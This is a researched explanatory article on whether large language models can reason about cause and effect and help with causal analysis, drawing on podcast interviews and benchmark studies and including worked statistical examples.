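*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tests whether models can work out causes from a passage of text, which is closer to the podcast's stories. Each of its 4,145 passages comes with three multiple-choice questions, one each about a cause or effect, the result of a new action, and what would have happened otherwise. To rule out recall, the researchers showed pairs of events to three advanced LLMs without the passages and kept only the pairs that all three judged to be unrelated. GPT-5 correctly answered 93 percent of the questions about causes or effects, 82 percent of those about actions and 72 percent of those about what would have happened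 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro scored within about a point of GPT-5 on each type. Guessing among the five options would give 20 percent.

Some passages state the cause outright, with words such as "because", so the 93 percent score partly measures reading comprehension. The 72 percent score matters more for the podcast's claims about actual causality, since the but-for test depends on what would have happened otherwise. It is a good score on unfamiliar material, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong.

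Training may close some of this gap. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) argue that LLMs still struggle with causal reasoning because there are too few practice questions with known answers. They had LLMs write small causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time and giving the variables meaningless names. Running the program with one variable changed gives the right answer to a "what if" question. Models trained on these systems improved on unseen medical material and on other researchers' tests, and they outperformed larger models from the same family that lacked this training. Clarke's team showed that training can teach shortcuts, but Astorga and colleagues made guessing harder by asking for the value of every affected variable instead of a single yes or no.

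### Are the models "causal parrots"?

*Causal Parrots*, which Zečević co-wrote in 2023, argues that LLMs get causal questions right by reciting causal facts from their training text. According to the paper, this gets around the rule that observations alone cannot settle causal questions, because the text already contains the missing causal assumptions. A model that recites will also repeat the text's errors. Zečević called the idea a conjecture because he and his colleagues had evidence but no proof.

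He also conceded to Molak that a student who did an experiment and a student who read about it will give the same answer in an exam. For well-established facts, reciting is therefore no less reliable than reasoning. The difference should appear when a question goes beyond what people have written.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on questions based on news stories published after the models' training. All four did worse than on older tests, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70 percent on the harder version. But that version also included misleading causal relationships, so the scores may not have dropped only because the stories were new. All four models are also now out of date. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that newer models can do more than repeat what they have memorized, at least when the passage they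 are given contains the evidence.

Zečević was particularly critical of what Kıcıman and Sharma had concluded from the Tübingen pairs. He accepted their results, but said some of the variables were so obscure that an LLM could only guess. GPT-4 scored 96 percent, which is far too high for guesswork, so if the names really are that uninformative, its correct answers on those pairs suggest memorization. When Molak asked, Zečević said the criticism did not extend to their other experiments, such as those on counterfactual reasoning.

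In the 2024 Causal Bandits Podcast episode *Open Source Causal AI & The Generative Revolution*, Molak asked Kıcıman whether LLMs are causal parrots and whether it matters. Kıcıman thought that they might reason causally someday, but said, "I don't think that they really are right now." He found it plausible that a model could learn cause and effect if that were the most efficient way to represent its training data. But it would be learning about language, which is not the same as the world, and he didn't know what it would do in situations its data did not cover. In the 2023 episode, he had left the question open. His 2024 comments predate the reasoning models that Clarke and Li tested.

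He was still excited about using LLMs, because an analyst can benefit from their knowledge whether or not the models reason. He suggested treating that knowledge as the beginning of a database of common sense, which a model could use to propose causes or point out gaps in an analyst's assumptions, with the expert keeping the final say. Even the best result on the COVID-19 lung graph would have needed an expert's corrections, because about nine of the proposed arrows were false and four true ones were missing.

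## Can language models make causal analysis easier to carry out?

Correcting a causal graph drafted by an LLM may still take less work than building one from scratch, as Sharma hoped in 2023. Statisticians have good methods for estimating how much a cause changes an outcome, but they usually need a causal graph first, and building one takes a lot of experts' time. Sharma said in the Microsoft Research episode that many analyses never happen because they require too much work upfront. The graph is also hard to check afterwards, so an analyst may report that a policy worked without knowing how good the graph was. He thought LLMs could help with both problems by drafting the graph and suggesting ways to test the result.

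### The four stages of an analysis

Sharma and Kıcıman created the DoWhy library as a teaching aid for a tutorial they gave. It divides an analysis into four stages, which Kıcıman told the Causal Bandits Podcast are necessary whatever statistical method the analyst prefers. An invented example illustrates them. A head teacher wants to know whether the school's after-school tutoring raises exam marks.

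1. **Model.** The analyst draws a causal graph. Pupils' earlier marks affect who gets tutoring and also affect later marks, so they are a confounder. An LLM could draft this graph from the school's documents. If a leaflet explains that teachers refer pupils who have fallen behind, for example, there should be an arrow from earlier marks to tutoring.
2. **Identify.** The analyst works out whether the data could answer the question if the graph is right, and which variables to adjust for. Here, earlier marks are enough. Adjusting for how much homework pupils did after joining would be a mistake, because tutoring may work by getting them to do more of it.
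3. **Estimate.** Software does the calculation. Tutored pupils score 8 points more than untutored pupils with the same earlier marks. Ordinary statistical packages already do this well, so an LLM has the least to add.
4. **Refute.** The analyst looks for signs that the answer is wrong. Kıcıman said that data can contradict an assumption but never prove it, since "If we could prove it, it wouldn't be an assumption."

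One way to refute a result is to use a negative control, a variable known not to affect the outcome, so its estimated effect should be zero. Suppose an LLM suggests using whether parents returned the school photograph order form on time. The analyst repeats the calculation for the untutored pupils, replacing tutoring with returning the form on time, and finds that this appears to raise marks by 5 points. If the gap is too large to be chance, something else must explain it. Perhaps parents who pay close attention to school matters return forms on time and also have children who do better in exams. If those parents are also more likely to choose tutoring, they account for some of the 8 points.

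The negative control reveals the problem but can't measure it, because the two biases may differ in size. Subtracting 5 from 8 therefore doesn't establish that tutoring adds 3 points. Suppose attentive parents add 10 points to a child's score. If 60 percent of the untutored pupils with punctual forms have such parents, compared with 10 percent of other untutored pupils, the form appears to add 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If 90 percent of tutored pupils have such parents, compared with 30 percent of untutored pupils, the parents account for 0.6 × 10 = 6 of the 8 points, and tutoring adds only 2.

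A poorly chosen negative control might not reveal confounding. For example, the day of the month on which a pupil was born also has no effect on marks, but it is unrelated to parents' attentiveness, so its estimated effect would be about zero even if the tutoring result were badly confounded. Sharma called the search for good negative controls "more of an art than science". He said LLMs seemed able to help in preliminary experiments, but gave no results.

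### The hedge fund and the newspaper

Kıcıman was most excited about questions that need several kinds of reasoning. At a university he visited, he met someone who had been an expert witness in a hedge fund's lawsuit against a newspaper. After the newspaper published an exposé, the fund's investors panicked and the fund collapsed. The fund wanted compensation, but this was during a financial crisis, when many other hedge funds also failed.

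The case begins with the but-for test. Would the fund have survived if the newspaper had not published? The witness can't answer that by logic alone and has to find out what happened to other funds. As an invented example, suppose that 60 percent of similar funds failed without bad press and 90 percent failed after a newspaper exposé. Then, of every 90 funds that failed after an exposé, 60 would have failed anyway. The exposé was a necessary cause of failure for the other 30, or one in three.

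This calculation assumes that an exposé never rescues a fund and that both groups were equally healthy beforehand. Journalists may well have investigated funds that already looked shaky, so the witness would have to go back to the causal graph and look for confounders. A one-in-three chance would also fall short if the court asked whether the exposé more likely than not caused the collapse. Data on hedge funds can't settle whether the newspaper was at fault. Kıcıman pointed out that publishing such stories may be exactly what a newspaper is supposed to do, so it might not be at fault even if it did cause the collapse.

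He hoped to automate some of this movement between logic and data. In the abstract for his March 2026 talk at MIT, he still listed breaking complicated questions into manageable parts as a benefit of LLMs, along with finding actual causes in complex narratives.

### Giving experts a draft

The DoWhy community has built some of these ideas into a library called PyWhy-LLM. PyWhy, the open-source organisation that now maintains DoWhy, describes the library as experimental. According to piwheels' *pywhyllm* (2025), version 0.1 came out in April 2025. A user enters a cause, an outcome and a list of other variables, and the library can prompt an LLM for likely confounders, a draft graph, criticisms of its arrows or possible negative controls. It can also prompt the LLM to suggest which variables to adjust for, although in 2024 Kıcıman described plans to use LLMs in the identification stage as tentative.

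PyWhy-LLM's sample code queries GPT-4 about smoking and lung cancer and builds the graph one pair of variables at a time. This approach did poorly on the newer graphs collected by Srivastava and colleagues, so a user with an unfamiliar problem may not get a draft as good as the example's.

The Causal Bandits Podcast's *Causal AI & Supply Chain* (2024) gives an early account of experts working from a draft. Ishansh Gupta, a lead data scientist at BMW Group, wanted a graph of how outside events affect the backlogs of the company's suppliers. He spent more than 50 hours interviewing about 25 experts. Then he read the Microsoft research on LLMs and tried the same task with a model. After two or three prompts, he had a graph that he described as really close to the experts'.

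Gupta also noticed that experts like to correct a draft and show what they know, so he recommended starting with the LLM's version. Kıcıman was delighted when Molak told him about this. He thought experts engage more when they can see that someone has already put in effort and how their knowledge will be used.

The time saved could be large, but Gupta gave no measure of how close the two graphs were. He also already had the experts' graph when he judged the LLM's, but a company starting from scratch would have no such graph to check its draft against. A draft may also influence the experts, who can easily cross out an implausible arrow but may not think of a cause the draft omits. A fair test would have some experts start from a draft and others from a blank page, then compare their hours and their graphs.

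Gupta's experience supports Kıcıman's view that LLMs reduce the effort of causal reasoning. In his 2026 abstract, Kıcıman claimed that they also reduce errors. Researchers can judge this second claim more easily from complete analyses, where they can compare the final answer with a known one.

### When the expert writes the plan

Netflix has used LLMs to run complete causal analyses since June 2026. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's software, oci-agent, which handles more than 100 analyses a month. A data scientist writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. An LLM then runs the analysis using fixed, tested code and reviews the results, acting as a critic. The data scientist receives the critic's report and a notebook that reproduces every number, and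 remains accountable for the conclusion.

The code combines two predictions about each person. One is the outcome they would have with the treatment (m1) and without it (m0). The other is the propensity score (e), the probability that someone with their characteristics would get the treatment. If T is 1 for people who were treated and 0 for everyone else, and Y is the actual outcome, each person's score is:

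m1 − m0 + T × (Y − m1) / e − (1 − T) × (Y − m0) / (1 − e)

The estimated effect is the average score. The first part of the score is the predicted effect, and the rest corrects for errors in the predictions. The estimate can be right in a large sample even if one of the two models is wrong, as long as the other is right and the plan includes every confounder.

The formula also shows why comparisons become unreliable when very few people like a given person get the treatment. If the model predicted a 0.8 chance that a subscriber who tried a new kind of entertainment would stay with Netflix, and the subscriber did stay (Y = 1), a propensity score of 0.1 gives a correction of (1 − 0.8) / 0.1 = 2. A score of 0.01 gives a correction of 20, so one unusual person can distort the average. When too many scores are extreme, oci-agent drops people whose scores fall outside 0.1 to 0.9, and the critic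 must report that the answer no longer covers everyone.

Netflix ran into this problem when it studied whether a new type of entertainment kept subscribers from leaving. Early users of anything new tend to be unusual, and most subscribers had a very low estimated chance of trying it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from the plan alone, ran a standard regression and wrote a polished report. With oci-agent, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. Nobody knows the true effect, and the smaller estimate applies to a narrower group of subscribers, so the gap isn't purely a corrected error. But a manager who read only the polished report would not have learned that few subscribers were suitable for comparison.

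Chou and colleagues also tested the system on artificial data with known answers. On ten datasets from a 2016 statistics competition, Sonnet 4.6 with the full workflow recovered the true effect in nine. When Sonnet had only the plan and a small sample of the data, its answers were unrelated to the true effects. This is a weak comparison because Sonnet could not run code, but the full workflow was also more accurate than a version in which Sonnet wrote and ran its own code.

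They then used Robert LaLonde's classic study of a job-training programme, in which an experiment found that training raised annual earnings by $1,794. Researchers often replace the experiment's control group with people from a general survey to see whether a method can still find the right answer. The test is hard because, with one of the two standard surveys, a simple comparison makes training appear to cut earnings by $15,205.

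An LLM might recite the $1,794 figure because it is famous, so the researchers disguised the data. They resampled it, renamed the columns and changed the trained workers' earnings by varying amounts, which changed the right answer. Sonnet's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar the right answer changed, so it was analysing the numbers rather than reciting the figure. On the disguised data, the full workflow had a median error of 19 percent with one survey and 52 percent with the other. The larger error is too big for most decisions, but the critic declined to certify the result in 19 of 20 trials with that survey.

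*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* supports the case for using tested code. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) used the same 2016 competition and gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions the human entrants received. They collected 20 separate programs. Three did not run, and five made enormous errors, in two cases more than 100 billion times the normal spread of the outcome. The eight that called an existing package for the main calculation were about as accurate as middling human entries, although their margins of error were less reliable. The worst failures all came from programs in which Codex wrote the statistical method itself.

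Anyone who looked at an error of 100 billion would notice it, and neither Codex nor the human entrants could see the data or the results before submitting. An analyst is more likely to miss the smaller errors. Still, eight of the 20 programs were unusable, which is a high failure rate for someone who plans to run only one.

### When the model has to design the study

At Netflix, the data scientist names the confounders, so oci-agent saves work mainly after the step that Sharma considered the bottleneck. *CauSciBench*, a benchmark by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, gives that step to LLMs as well. It has more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and artificial scenarios. In one, based on a study by the economist David Card, the model gets survey data on young men and must estimate the effect of education on earnings. Ambitious men may both study longer and earn more, so Card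 used living near a college as an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment.

Models were much worse at choosing a method for real studies than for textbook or artificial problems. GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 on real studies and 82 on each of the other two kinds. OpenAI's o3 did better on real studies, at 65. It picked the same outcome variable as the original researchers 95 percent of the time, but matched only 52 percent on the variables to adjust for. That last figure may understate its performance, because a different set of variables isn't always wrong. The models also tended to default to ordinary regression, which wouldn't account for ambition in Card's example.

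*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) likewise found that models have more trouble with the details of a research design than with the calculations. gentic.news' *New AI Benchmark Exposes Critical Gap in Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that the LLM named the right general strategy 84 percent of the time but got the whole design right only 30 percent.

Newer models do better. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on invented situations that each came with a story and a table of data. Every model could recover the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. This task is close to Sharma's suggestion of giving an LLM a system's documentation, but the researchers generated each story from its graph and checked that the two agreed, while real documentation leaves things out.

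The models differed much more on whether the data could answer the question. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unrecorded property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The question is about the average effect of irrigation across all farmers, but the subsidy reveals the effect only for farmers whose decision it changes, even though it looks like an ideal instrumental variable. Without further assumptions, the correct response is to decline to answer. The models' most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be estimated when it could not, and this error usually involved an instrument.

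GPT-6 Astra was the best at these decisions. On an exam modelled on real datasets, it got 96 percent of the questions that were marked simply right or wrong, and it got 90 percent on a harder exam. Some other models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. All of the models were overconfident about their estimates, and their 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. A head teacher who was told that tutoring was worth between 7 and 9 points, when the data allowed anything from 2 to 14, might spend money with far too much confidence.

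Models do worse when they must also decide which experiments to run. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on failing systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, each with about 25 controls and a limit of 15 experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found a working repair and explained the cause correctly in 43 percent of cases. It found a working repair only 6 percent of the time when a system had two independent faults. The researchers assigned the controls' roles at random, so general knowledge was of little use. ACED is therefore a harsh test of Sharma's proposal, which relies on LLMs knowing how familiar systems work.

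### Experts and beginners

Sharma hoped that more people would adopt causal methods, which could mean experts doing more analyses or people without training doing their first. Netflix's data scientists can write a plan and recognise a bad comparison, and the experts at BMW knew the suppliers. Even for these experts, the evidence that language models speed up the work is informal. Gupta compared his 50 hours of interviews with a few prompts, while Chou and colleagues measured accuracy and counted analyses but did not time anyone.

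For people who need more guidance, the best evidence comes from software without an LLM. In *Scaffolding responsible software use*, Perrett, Hill and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to estimate a causal effect using thinkCausal, a point-and-click program that guides the user through the analysis; bartCause, an R package that applies the same kind of statistical model; or software and a method of their own choice. Only the thinkCausal group reliably got accurate results. Because bartCause uses the same kind of model, thinkCausal's guidance and ease of use probably made the difference. Its users also finished sooner, according to *thinkCausal*, a summary from IES, the US government agency that funded the project.

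The same team built thinkCausal and ran the trial, so an independent repeat would be useful. But the result agrees with the oci-agent tests, in which a fixed procedure greatly improved the same LLM's answers. An LLM combined with such a procedure would probably help beginners too, but none of these LLM studies had beginners do an analysis with and without the model's help. Because thinkCausal guides people from uploading their data to displaying the results, its trial also provides little evidence about whether a beginner would notice a confounder missing from a graph that an LLM had drafted.
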